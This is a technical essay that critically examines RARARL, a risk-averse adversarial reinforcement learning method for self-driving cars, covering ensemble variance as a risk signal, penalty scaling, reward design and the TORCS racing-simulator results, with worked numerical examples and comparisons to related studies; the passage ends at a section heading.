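Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | M)] + Var(E[Z | M])

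Here Z is the return of an action and M is the unknown true model of the environment. The first term, the aleatoric part, is the randomness that would remain if M were known, averaged over the possible models. The second term, the epistemic part, is how much the expected return varies across those models. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition for a driver that also weighs the worst outcomes more heavily. A Q-value is an expected return, so the variance between RARARL's heads estimates only the second term.

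Suppose an action returns 20 if all goes well and −2 if the car crashes, and the driver thinks the chance of a crash is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. The expected return is 20 in the first case and 17.8 in the second, so the epistemic variance is 1.1², or about 1.2. The aleatoric variance is 0 in the first case and 43.6 in the second, which averages 21.8 and brings the total variance to 23. If the driver had instead learned from long experience that the chance is exactly 5%, the total would still be 23, but all of it would be aleatoric. Ten well-trained heads would each value the action at about 18.9, so the variance among their estimates would be close to zero.

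The action is as dangerous as before, but RARARL's risk measure no longer detects the danger. The mean of 18.9 includes the crashes, so a driver would still avoid the action if a safe one were worth 19. If the safe action were worth 18.5, the driver would choose the action that leads to a crash one time in twenty, as it would after ordinary training.

The variance between heads falls gradually with more tries. If each head averaged its own resample of n tries, this variance would be about 23/n, which is 2.3 after ten tries and 0.23 after a hundred. The variance of the return would stay at 23.

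The variance also fails to reveal dangers that have not yet occurred. There is a 60% chance that ten tries of this action contain no crash. Every resample then consists of returns of 20, so every head values the action at 20 and the variance is again zero. Resampling can make the heads disagree about a crash only after the first crash and before they have learned how often it happens.

The variance between heads is still somewhat useful as a sign of danger during training. The 23 in 23/n is the variance of the outcome, so after the same number of tries the heads disagree more about a gamble than about an action with a steady return. If the protagonist avoids an action because the heads disagree about it, it stops collecting data on that action, which keeps n small. The adversary also keeps changing, so the protagonist's older experience goes out of date. But these effects depend on how training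 goes, and they don't make the variance proportional to the chance of a crash.

Some of the randomness in RARARL comes from the method itself. The protagonist's network has no input showing whether the adversary moves next, so the same action in the same image only sometimes leads to a crash, even in a deterministic simulator. With enough training against a fixed adversary, the heads' estimates would converge to the average outcome.

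### The variance that RARARL cites

Pan and colleagues say that a paper on a different quantity inspired them to model risk as the variance of value functions. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2016), in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*, estimate the variance of the return itself, the quantity that stays at 23 in the example. Their method works for a fixed policy and rests on two equations. J(x) is the expected return from state x, M(x) is the expected square of that return, and x′ is the next state:

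J(x) = r(x) + γE[J(x′)]

M(x) = r(x)² + 2γr(x)E[J(x′)] + γ²E[M(x′)]

The second equation follows from squaring the return, which is the current reward plus γ times the return from the next state. A program can learn M from experience step by step, much as it learns J. The variance is then M − J². For the action with a known 5% risk, J is 18.9 and M is 0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 4 = 380.2, so the variance is 380.2 − 357.2 = 23.

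The difference between the two variances was clear at the time, since Tamar and colleagues distinguish theirs from an earlier measure that mixes random outcomes with uncertainty about the model. RARARL's variance leaves out random outcomes altogether, so it differs from theirs even more than the earlier measure does.

Pan's group says it did not use the 2016 method because the method assumes a limited number of states. The proofs do assume finitely many states, but Tamar's group designed the method for problems with too many states to list, and it approximates J and M from a small set of features. Other obstacles are more serious for a camera-based driver. The guarantees hold for a fixed policy and linear approximation, whereas RARARL's policy changes constantly and its network is nonlinear. The estimated variance can also be negative, because J and M have separate errors. In the example,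 an estimate of 350 for M would give a variance of −7. Tamar's group offers ways to prevent this in the linear case.

### Random priors for situations without data

The opposite problem is that heads may agree because none of them has seen a crash. Osband and colleagues argued in 2018 that resampling can't create uncertainty that is absent from the data. If every reward so far has been zero, for instance, an ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. Their simple remedy is to add a second network with fixed random weights, called a *prior function*, to each member. The member's estimate is the sum of the two networks' outputs.

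Suppose the priors of two members output 3 and −3 in a familiar state whose true value is 20. Training brings the adjustable networks to 17 and 23, so both members estimate 20. In an unfamiliar state, the priors might output −1 and 4. If the adjustable networks still output 17 and 23, the estimates are 16 and 27, and this disagreement indicates a lack of data. Without priors, both members might have output 20 again. Osband's group proved that a version of this method, which also adds random noise to the data, gives exactly the right uncertainty for linear models with normally distributed errors. The evidence for deep networks is experimental.

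Prior functions do not help with a known 5% risk. The 2018 paper illustrates why with a coin. After many flips, the estimated chance of heads settles at one half and the uncertainty about it disappears, but each flip is still random. Osband's group was interested in exploration, for which only the uncertainty that more data can reduce is useful, whereas a cautious driver also needs to account for the randomness that remains.

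### A truck at a blind junction

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In their simulation, a 12-metre truck approaches a junction from 200 metres away and has to give way to crossing cars. Obstacles hide the cars until the truck is close. Every second, the agent driving the truck chooses to stop, keep its speed or go. It earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or a near miss. To produce more collisions, the researchers made the crossing cars ignore the truck. They trained every agent five times, for three million steps each, and tested each one on 1,000 new trips.

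To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, a network was trained to predict the whole distribution of returns. Its input includes a probability, such as 0.1, and its output is the value that the return stays below with that probability. In sparse traffic, an agent that maximised the average of this distribution collided on 10.8% of trips and took 15.8 seconds to cross, while a plain DQN collided on 10.7%. An agent that maximised the average of the worst half of outcomes (CVaR at a level of 0.5) collided on only 0.1% of trips but took 24.0 seconds.

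In one simulated example, the agent with many collisions estimated a small probability of a negative return, yet it drove towards the junction at full speed because the average return favoured doing so. Rewards were discounted by 5% per second, so by a rough calculation ten points are worth 4.4 after 15.8 seconds and 2.9 after 24. If one trip in nine or so ends in a collision at about the same time, the fast policy still averages about 3.5, which is more than 2.9. The agent's estimates already included the danger, so more data would not have helped, and neither would a measure of ensemble disagreement that shrinks as data accumulate. The comparison did not include an ensemble, so the drop in collisions from 10.8% to 0.1% is evidence for training on the distribution of outcomes, not for RARARL's use of ensemble variance.

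To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the researchers used ten complete networks with prior functions. Each network had its own replay buffer, which received each step with a probability of 50%, so the networks' training data stayed different. In training, the crossing cars had desired speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. In the test, the researchers raised the maximum in increments to 25 metres per second. The truck started close to the junction with a clear view so that no cars were hidden. When the variance of the ten Q-values exceeded a threshold, a backup rule stopped the truck if it could still stop before the junction.

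Collisions rose markedly with the speed of the cars when no threshold was used. A strict threshold kept collisions close to zero, but more trips ran out of time. In one example, where a car approached at 23 metres per second, the truck waited with the threshold but pulled out and was hit without it. The ensemble thus detected a danger that was absent from training, although the agent needed a safe alternative to benefit from the detection.

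The paper is named after its combined method, which uses an ensemble whose members each estimate a distribution. The table shows results in dense traffic like that in training. In the last two rows, the truck stops when the uncertainty is too high.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Distribution of outcomes | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble with priors | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
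| Combined | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Combined, stops for random outcomes | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Combined, stops for random outcomes or disagreement | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The difference between the last two rows supports RARARL's basic idea. Letting disagreement also trigger a stop eliminated the remaining collisions, even in familiar traffic, but added 1.7 seconds. Hoel and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in the speed test, where the threshold also reduced collisions at the speeds used in training. They suggest that some situations leading to collisions are rare in training, so the ensemble remains uncertain about them. If that is correct, disagreement can help identify rare crashes because they are rare, but it becomes less useful for this as an adversary makes the situations leading to them more common.

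When the ensemble had weak priors or few members, the spread of its estimates was too small or too inaccurate to identify the fast cars reliably. Hoel's group considered prior strength and ensemble size relatively unimportant in familiar traffic, though the figures are less clear-cut. The collision rate was 3.0% without priors and 1.5% with priors at the chosen strength, but the average crossing time also rose from 29.4 to 38.0 seconds, so part of the improvement may come from slower driving. Priors that are too strong also cause problems, because the adjustable networks cannot easily cancel them out. The ensemble took 72 hours to train on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for the DQN.

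RARARL's ensemble is simpler than Hoel's ten networks. Its heads share all but their last layer, it has no prior functions, and its masks may leave the heads training on nearly identical data. It therefore probably detects unfamiliar situations less well. Pan's group reports rewards and crashes but not how the variance behaves before a crash, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Detecting unfamiliar traffic today

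Driving researchers still use ensembles widely, and recent designs try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attaches several heads to one shared network, as RARARL does, but each head estimates a distribution of returns. The method measures aleatoric uncertainty by the spread within a distribution, and epistemic uncertainty by either the distance between the heads' distributions or how much their averages of the worst outcomes differ.

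*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) objects to the plain variance between ensemble members because it mixes randomness in the environment with lack of knowledge. With limited data, a large variance may come from too few tries or from a very random outcome, and the variance alone does not show which. In the paper's filter, each ensemble member predicts a distribution, and the filter measures the divergence between those distributions.

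Evidence on how well disagreement works as a warning is mixed. Li and colleagues' uncertainty estimate, which uses five ensemble members with prior functions, rose sharply when their simulated car met a junction blocked by three wrecked cars, but this was a single staged scene. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 moments of highest uncertainty from its driving system's run through a full simulated benchmark. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. The other 17 had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 scenes contained a collision, and nine more contained other unsafe behaviour, such as stopping for no reason.

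Seven collisions in 100 scenes is probably far more than in 100 random moments of driving, so the signal has some connection with danger. But using it to interrupt the car would cause about five interruptions without a collision or unsafe act for every one with either. Judging the signal as a crash detector would also require knowing how many collisions happened when uncertainty was low.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compares methods for recognising unfamiliar scenes in Shifts, a dataset of real traffic recorded in six cities. The test scenes include two cities and several kinds of weather that are missing from the training data. The score is the probability that a method rates a random unfamiliar scene as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Two kinds of five-member ensemble scored 52.1% and 50.9%, barely better than guessing and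 slightly worse than a single model of each kind (52.8% and 51.8%).

The models in this test predict where vehicles will go, not the value of actions, so the result does not carry over directly to RARARL. A new city may also look different without changing how cars move. But the scenes did contain usable evidence, because De Vita's method reached 71.0% on the same data without an ensemble. It hides the second half of the path a vehicle has just driven and trains a small additional network to predict it from the first half. The score is the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the actual path. The prediction error alone reached 51.0%, barely better than guessing.

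The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes the detection of unfamiliar situations in motion prediction as a recent and relatively underexplored research area. Few of the tests measure whether a warning comes in time. De Vita and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that, like RARARL's, used a deep Q-network. Their score was better than comparable methods at detecting a collision one second before it happened, when a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 15 metres from impact.

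## How the risk terms and the reward change each player's choices

The truck in Hoel and colleagues' experiment stopped when its ensemble disagreed too much. RARARL has no such threshold. Each player instead adjusts the value of every action by the disagreement about it, then picks the action with the highest adjusted value. Pan and colleagues define the adjusted values as

Protagonist: Q(s, a) − λ Var(s, a)

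Adversary: Q(s, a) + λ Var(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the mean of the player's ten heads, Var(s, a) is their variance, and λ is a constant that sets how much the heads' disagreement counts. The amount subtracted for the protagonist is the *risk-averse term*, and the amount added for the adversary is the *risk-seeking term*. The adversary's Q-values estimate the negative of the ordinary reward, so a crash raises them.

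### A choice between two actions

Suppose eight of the protagonist's ten heads estimate the value of action A at 1.0 and two estimate it at −1.5, perhaps because only those two were trained on a crash. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1.0. All ten heads estimate the value of action B at 0.45, so its variance is zero. If the adversary's estimates are the negatives of these and λ is 0.1, the players choose as follows.

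| Player | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist, mean only | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Protagonist, with risk-averse term | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| Adversary, mean only | −0.50 | −0.45 | B |
| Adversary, with risk-seeking term | −0.40 | −0.45 | A |

The risk terms reverse both players' choices. The protagonist gives up 0.05 of expected return to avoid the disputed action, and the adversary gives up the same amount to take it. Any λ above 0.05 would have this effect.

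### How large λ should be

The right λ depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the mean of A rises to 5 and its variance to 100. With λ still at 0.1, the protagonist values A at −5 and B at 4.5, so its narrow preference for B becomes a strong one. If the designer instead divides the rewards by ten, A is worth 0.049 and B 0.045, and the protagonist goes back to A. To keep the original behaviour, the designer would have to divide λ by ten in the first case and multiply it by ten in the second.

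Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Alternative to Variance* that rescaling the reward may also change which policy is best when a method penalises the variance of the return. They replace the variance with the *Gini deviation*, which is half the average distance between two random draws of the return. Like the standard deviation, it grows in proportion to the reward. With a penalty of 0.1 times the standard deviation, the protagonist would value A at 0.40 in the original units and at 4.0 after the reward is multiplied by ten, and would prefer B in both cases.

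*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later compared nine such measures and found that variance-based penalties made learning unstable, while the Gini deviation worked consistently. Both studies trained policies directly on the spread of whole returns, so the instability may not carry over to RARARL, but the scaling problem does because it follows from simple arithmetic.

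Even with fixed rewards, the effect of a constant λ changes during training. Q-values usually start near zero and grow as the car learns to drive further, so the heads' estimates can differ more. More data then brings the estimates closer together. The penalty may therefore be strong at one stage of training and negligible at another.

In the 2018 abstract, Pan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for the protagonist and 1 for the adversary. With a λ of 1, the adversary would take an action with a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 1.0 for the driver, even though that action helps the driver on average. Its value to the adversary is −1.4 + 1 = −0.4, which is more than the −0.45 it gets from B. In the 2019 paper, they use 0.1 for both players, and the adversary would reject that action. They don't explain the figure of 0.1 or report results for other values in either version, but in the 2019 paper they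 give a reason for making the two constants equal.

### When the game is zero-sum

The reason is that equal constants supposedly make the game *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The rewards themselves are zero-sum whatever λ is, since the adversary receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. The claim about λ can only concern the adjusted values, which add up to

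(Q_P + Q_A) − λ(Var_P − Var_A)

where P stands for the protagonist and A for the adversary. This sum is always zero only if the adversary's Q-values are the exact negative of the protagonist's and the two variances are equal. The table above assumed both.

In RARARL, the two players' Q-values and variances are unlikely to match, because the players have separate heads with different starting weights and each learns only from its own steps. If the protagonist's variance for an action is 1.0 and the adversary's is 0.2, the adjusted values add up to −0.08 even when the Q-values match. Unlimited data wouldn't make the Q-values match either, because what follows an action depends on who took it. The protagonist has the next ten steps to recover after the adversary steers right, whereas the adversary may move next after the protagonist does.

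Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, studied a game in which one player wins a point from the other whenever both pick the same of two options. When both players dislike risk, one can sometimes change its strategy in a way that leaves both better off by their own standards, so the game is no longer purely competitive. Giving the players opposite attitudes to risk avoids this problem, at least as long as they see the same uncertainty, because a risk-seeking adversary values the uncertainty that the protagonist dislikes.

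The zero-sum property matters because RARL's guaranteed minimum return depends on it. Setting the constants equal doesn't extend that guarantee to RARARL's adjusted values.

### Cautious in training, neutral in the test

The risk terms affect which actions the players take in training, but they don't appear in the target that the printed algorithm learns from. That target still uses the highest ordinary Q-value in the next state.

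Suppose a driver can enter a narrow gap, after which only A is possible, or stay behind, after which only B is possible. Neither move earns any reward by itself, and discounting is negligible. If each head has its own target, the heads' estimates differ for entering the gap as well as for A, and the risk-averse term keeps the driver out. If the heads share an averaged target, they all estimate the value of entering at 0.5, so the driver enters. Their estimates then differ only once the driver is in the gap, where A is the only option.

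*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty in the learning target by subtracting a multiple of the estimated variance from the value of the next action. In one version, the estimate comes from an ensemble of value tables, each of which has a 50% chance of learning from a given step. With this penalty, entering the gap would be worth 0.40 and staying behind 0.45, even if the ensemble agreed about the gap itself. Penalties in the target also add up over time. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 at every future step lowers a value by about 1, so a λ that suits RARARL could be far too large for this method.

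Panda and colleagues cap the variance estimate and prove that the learned values converge. The proof requires the estimate to be bounded but does not require it to be accurate, so it does not guarantee that the resulting policy avoids danger. In their experiments, which included a simulated manufacturing process but no driving, the method reduced the variance of returns by up to 83%.

At test time, RARARL drops the penalty and picks the action with the highest mean. In the two-action example, the driver that avoided A during training would take it at test time, because A's mean is 0.50 and the other action's is 0.45. Any extra caution in the trained driver must come from how the risk terms changed its training data.

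The risk terms may not change the choice in training. The algorithm selects actions by the adjusted value, but in training each player follows one randomly chosen head, not the mean. These rules are compatible if the player subtracts the penalty from the chosen head's own estimate. In that case, the eight optimistic heads would value A at 0.9 and still choose it, and the two pessimistic heads would avoid it even without the penalty, so the penalty would change the choice only if λ exceeded 0.55.

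### Who gathers data on risky actions

If the risk-averse term works as intended, the driver tries disputed actions only when it acts at random. Once random actions have fallen to 2% of the total, it randomly picks any given one of its nine actions about once every 450 steps. At that rate, it would try a given disputed action about 22 times in 10,000 visits to the same situation.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how this kind of caution can keep an agent from learning an acceptable path. In their maze, a short path costs 2 points, or 20 if a guard is there, and a longer path always costs 4. The agent must keep its average cost in the worst 5% of trips below 5, so only the long path is acceptable. An existing risk-averse method learned to take the long path in 60% of training runs when the guard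 appeared 15% of the time, but in only 30% of runs when the guard appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path.

Their remedy is to explore with a separate, more optimistic policy. Where its value estimates disagree, this policy uses rewards near the high end and costs near the low end, but it still accounts for the risk from the guard. The agent then found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs. This way of exploring is nearly the reverse of RARARL, whose driver avoids disagreement in training and ignores it in testing.

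In RARARL, the adversary is supposed to supply the missing experience by taking the disputed action, A, after which the protagonist has to drive on from there. The protagonist learns to recover from such situations but learns little about A itself, because that step goes into the adversary's replay buffer. If the protagonist's two pessimistic heads are right about A, its mean value estimate for A may still be too high at test time, when the penalty no longer applies.

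The adversary also favors actions that are uncertain by its own estimates, not the protagonist's. Because the algorithm replays the adversary's steps so often, the adversary's heads may already give similar estimates for an action on which the protagonist's heads still differ.

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) address this mismatch in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They train up to 32 simulated road users at once with a single shared network. In each episode, half of them are "probing" agents, which get an extra reward when the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours rises. The others simply learn to drive. Uncertainty is measured by how much the network's outputs vary over five runs with different units randomly switched off. The reward depends on the increase in uncertainty, since an agent rewarded for the level could just drive up to a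 neighbour whose uncertainty was already high.

As in RARARL, the disruption starts only after a period of ordinary driving, which here lasts for the first half of training. Unlike RARARL, the method has no risk-averse term, so the ordinary drivers have no incentive to avoid situations that make them uncertain.

Training with probing agents helped the policy reach its goal more often on two datasets it had not seen in training, but did not clearly reduce collisions. Compared with the same kind of training without probing agents, the policy's score rose from 97.97% to 99.12% on nuPlan and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2. The collision rate hardly changed, going from 9.61% to 9.53% on nuPlan and from 9.66% to 9.84% on Argoverse 2. On new scenes from Waymo, the dataset used in training, it rose from 1.92% to 2.25%. Marvi and colleagues define the score as reaching the goal without a collision,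 but a score of 99% and a collision rate above 9% can't both hold unless the two measures count collisions differently.

Their results do support using uncertainty to find difficult situations. Among the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty, 14.96% ended in a collision, a departure from the road or an unfinished trip, compared with 1.01% among the 10% with the lowest.

### What the reward does by itself

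RARARL also discourages crashes through its reward. While the car is neither stuck nor damaged, each step earns

r = 0.025 v (cos α − |sin α| − 2p/w)

where v is the car's speed, α is the angle between its direction of travel and the road, p is its distance from the centre of the road and w is the road's width. The expression in brackets is 1 for a car driving straight along the centre. It falls to 0 for a car driving straight along the edge, or for one crossing the centre at 45 degrees. If the car is stuck or damaged, the reward is −2.5 instead. This is the *catastrophe reward*.

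Pan and colleagues call the design asymmetric because good driving earns small rewards and a catastrophe brings a very negative one. The asymmetry depends on the speed, for which the paper gives no unit. At a speed of 20, a perfect step earns 0.5, so a catastrophe cancels the reward from five such steps, while at 100 it cancels the reward from only one.

The penalty is also the same for a light scrape and a high-speed crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a fixed, hand-set penalty as the simplest way to represent safety, and lists alternatives that depend on the damage or the speed of impact. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adjusts its penalty according to the car's speed at impact, measured as a fraction of its top speed.

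If a crash ends the episode, the driver also loses its later rewards. At 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, their discounted total is about 50, or twenty times the penalty, so most of the deterrent would come from lost progress. But some drivers in the 2019 tests averaged worse than −2.5 in catastrophe reward per episode, so some episodes must have continued after the first penalised step.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tests how much risk a reward allows by comparing a trip that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked, without discounting. Seven of nine published driving rewards gave the crash a higher score. Under all nine, a car could drive as dangerously as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be preferred to a parked one.

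RARARL's reward would also fail this test, because it ranks a car that crashes halfway through a trip above one that stays parked. On a 1,000-step trip that earns 0.5 per step, the car that crashes scores 250 − 2.5 = 247.5, while the parked car scores at most zero. The penalty would have to be a hundred times larger to reverse the order. This ranking matters less on a simulated race track than on a public road. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that heavy penalties can teach a car not to move. RARARL guards against this by penalising a stuck car as well.

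The catastrophe reward lowers the mean value of a dangerous action once the heads learn about the danger, and it still does so at test time. The risk-averse term affects the choice of action only during training, and only while the heads disagree. The paper describes a single training reward, so its plain DQN presumably trained with the catastrophe reward too. If so, that reward alone can't explain why RARARL did better.

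However, the reward does affect the size of the risk-averse term. Suppose the catastrophe reward were −5 and the two pessimistic heads therefore valued A at −4.0. The mean would fall from 0.5 to 0, and the variance would rise from 1.0 to 4.0. The protagonist's adjusted value would drop by 0.8, with 0.5 from the lower mean and 0.3 from the higher variance. If all ten heads later valued A at 0, the variance would disappear and only the effect on the mean would remain.

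The protagonist gets more reward at higher speeds, so an adversary with the opposite reward can gain by slowing the car down as well as by crashing it. Some driving researchers have therefore stopped making the two rewards exact opposites. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a version in which the adversary receives an additional reward, and *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the adversary a goal focused on causing safety-critical events.

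### Disagreement about good outcomes

Variance treats unusually high and unusually low estimates alike. Suppose eight heads estimate the value of action C at 0 and two estimate it at 2.5. C then has the same mean (0.5) and variance (1.0) as A, so the protagonist values both at 0.40 and prefers B. But the two unusual estimates for A indicate a risk of a crash, while those for C may reflect a better way to take a bend.

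*Semi-variance*, one of the nine measures in the 2025 comparison, counts only values below the mean. It is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for C. With λ = 0.1, the protagonist would value A at 0.42 and C at 0.48, so it would still avoid A but would choose C over B. Semi-variance has the same scaling problem as variance, and with only ten heads, its value may depend on one or two heads.

With the ordinary variance, the protagonist can even reject an action that no head rates below the alternative. If eight heads estimate an action's value at 0.45, the same as B, and two estimate it at 20.45, the mean is 4.45 and the variance is 64. The adjusted value is −1.95, so the protagonist chooses B. Such large differences are most likely early in training, when a few heads may have learned about a useful manoeuvre before the others. Bootstrapped DQN was designed to explore in these cases, and the risk-averse term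 discourages that exploration.

The adversary has the corresponding problem. With its risk-seeking term, it values C at −0.40 and prefers it to B, although the heads disagree only about how much the driver might gain. It may therefore use some of its few turns on actions that pose no danger. Measuring disagreement about the worst outcomes alone, as in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, would be more selective, because disagreement only about how well a good trip might go would produce no penalty for the driver and no bonus for an adversary.

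## The 2019 racing-simulator experiment

Pan and colleagues tested RARARL in TORCS, a racing simulator from 2000. They trained and tested it on a single track, the Michigan Speedway oval, with no other traffic. The driving agent received only camera images as input, and the main danger was the wall. No other group appears to have published a test of the complete method, so the evidence for it comes largely from one table of results.

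### Six drivers and three tests

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers trained six drivers. One was a plain DQN with a single set of value estimates, and the other five each had an ensemble of ten heads. Of those five, one trained without any disturbance. Two trained with a random action after every ten of their own, one with the risk-averse term and one without it. The last two trained with a learned adversary that acted on the same schedule. One of these drivers and its adversary both ignored the variance, while the other driver and adversary used both risk terms, which is the full RARARL method.

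The experiment uses a driver with a learned adversary but no risk terms in place of RARL. This driver keeps RARARL's turn-taking and ensemble, so comparing it with RARARL is a fair test of the risk terms, but it doesn't show how RARARL would perform compared with the original RARL.

The drivers otherwise trained under the same conditions: they had the same learning rate and the same number of stored steps per update, and all disturbances began at the same point in training. Differences in the results should therefore come from the listed ingredients or from chance, unless the shared settings suited one driver better than the others.

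Each driver then took three tests. In one, it drove undisturbed. In another, one action was chosen at random for every ten the driver chose. In the third, a trained adversary chose that action instead. The table shows the catastrophe reward per episode, which is −2.5 for every step on which the car is stuck or damaged, so a perfect score is zero.

| Driver | Undisturbed | Random actions | Trained adversary |
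|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance, risk-averse term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, learned adversary, both risk terms (RARARL) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

RARARL has the best score in all three tests, and it is the only driver that the disturbances hardly affected. The ranking of the six drivers under attack also follows a sensible pattern that chance alone would seldom produce. The ensemble does better than the plain DQN, training with disturbances helps, a learned adversary helps more than random actions, and the risk terms help with either kind of disturbance.

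### Which ingredients help

Four of the drivers form a two-by-two comparison. Their scores against the trained adversary were as follows.

| Disturbance in training | Without risk terms | With risk terms |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Learned adversary | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Under attack, the risk-averse term improved the result by only 0.1 for the driver that had trained with random actions. For the driver that had trained with a learned adversary, the risk terms improved the result by 0.9, removing nine tenths of the remaining penalty.

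One possible explanation is that a cautious driver avoids risky situations and random actions seldom force it into them, so it gets little practice in recovering unless a risk-seeking adversary puts it there.

The experiment can't confirm this, because RARARL adds both risk terms at once. Pan and colleagues credit both, but they didn't train a risk-averse driver against a neutral adversary, or a neutral driver against a risk-seeking one. The whole gain of 0.9 might come from the adversary's term. The risk-averse term had only a small effect under random disturbance, which is consistent with that but is only indirect evidence.

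The pattern is different when the test disturbances are random. The risk-averse term improved the score of the driver trained with random actions by 0.6 (from −1.0 to −0.4), and the two risk terms improved the score of the driver trained with an adversary by 0.4 (from −0.5 to −0.1). The risk-averse term therefore helps without a learned adversary, at least against the kind of disturbance the driver met in training. The risk-averse driver trained with random actions did slightly better in this test than the one trained with an adversary and no risk terms, an exception to the researchers' general conclusion that training with random disturbances gives less robust drivers.

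On an undisturbed track, most of the improvement came from having any disturbance in training. Random actions raised the ensemble's score from −0.90 to −0.10, probably because they taught the driver to get back on course after its own mistakes. Training with a learned adversary but no risk terms gave a lower score than random actions, −0.30, and adding the risk terms removed this disadvantage.

The ensemble itself accounts for much of the improvement under disturbance. Against the trained adversary, RARARL scored 3.9 points better than the plain DQN. The ensemble contributed 1.5 of these points, the learned adversary another 1.5, and the risk terms 0.9. When the test used random actions instead, the improvement was 2.9 points, 1.9 of them from the ensemble alone. The ensemble produced these gains without using the variance among its heads. It helped either because it explored differently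 or because the average of ten heads is less prone to error than a single estimate. Pan and colleagues gave the second reason in their 2018 abstract and compared the ensemble to a vote.

### From penalty points to crashes

Pan and colleagues conclude that their driver has "substantially fewer" crashes than drivers trained without an adversary. The table doesn't include a crash count, though, and a count can't be calculated directly from the scores.

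Dividing a score by −2.5 gives the average number of catastrophic steps per episode. The plain DQN scored −4.0 under attack, an average of 1.6, so some episodes must have contained more than one such step. It would get this score if 80% of episodes had two catastrophic steps each and the rest had none, or if 10% had sixteen each and the rest had none.

RARARL's score of −0.1 corresponds to 0.04 catastrophic steps per episode. An episode with a catastrophe has at least one such step, so at most about 4% of the episodes included one. The number of catastrophic steps fell by a factor of 40 compared with the plain DQN. The share of episodes with a catastrophe may have fallen just as much, or by far less. For example, if it was 10% for the plain DQN and 4% for RARARL, it fell only by a factor of 2.5.

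The score also penalizes a stuck car in the same way as a damaged one. A car that hits the wall and bounces off may receive one penalty, while a car that comes to rest beside the track may receive several without any collision. Part of RARARL's advantage could therefore come from getting stuck less often or for a shorter time. The collision rate (the share of episodes with a crash) would have distinguished crashes from getting stuck.

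The events in the table are too frequent to count as rare by the standards of road traffic. Even without disturbances, on an empty oval, the plain DQN had about one catastrophic step for every three episodes, and RARARL had about one for every 31. This improvement doesn't show whether the method would help a driver that already crashes only once in many thousands of trips, because that driver's heads and its adversary would have far fewer crashes to learn from.

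The small differences in the table mean little. The paper doesn't state the number of test episodes, but if there were 100, the three best undisturbed scores (−0.08, −0.09 and −0.10) would each correspond to about three or four catastrophic steps. The advantage of RARARL over training with simple random actions could then depend on a single step.

### Safer or just slower?

A driver can avoid crashes by going slowly, and the truck in Hoel and colleagues' experiment paid for most of its safety with time.

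Pan and colleagues tracked two other measures relevant to this. *Total progress* is the driving reward without the catastrophe penalty. *Pure progress* also drops the deduction for distance from the centre of the road, since a good driver doesn't always need to be there. They plotted both over the course of training and reported from the curves that the trained adversary lowered the reward more than random actions did. They didn't give average speeds or discuss how fast the six drivers went.

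If the progress curves add up the reward over an episode, a slow car can score higher than a fast one that crashes early. A car that earns 0.25 per step for 1,000 steps scores 250, while a car that is twice as fast and earns 0.5 per step but crashes after 300 steps scores 150. So even if RARARL's driver did better on both progress and catastrophes, it may simply have driven more slowly.

More recent driving studies make this easier to check. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* reports the success rate, collision rate and average speed separately, over 200 test episodes. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains a driver to withstand occasional attacks and compares it with one trained using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without attacks, both drivers completed every trip, but the attack-trained driver was slower, a difference that success rates alone would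 not show.

### The best moment of a single run

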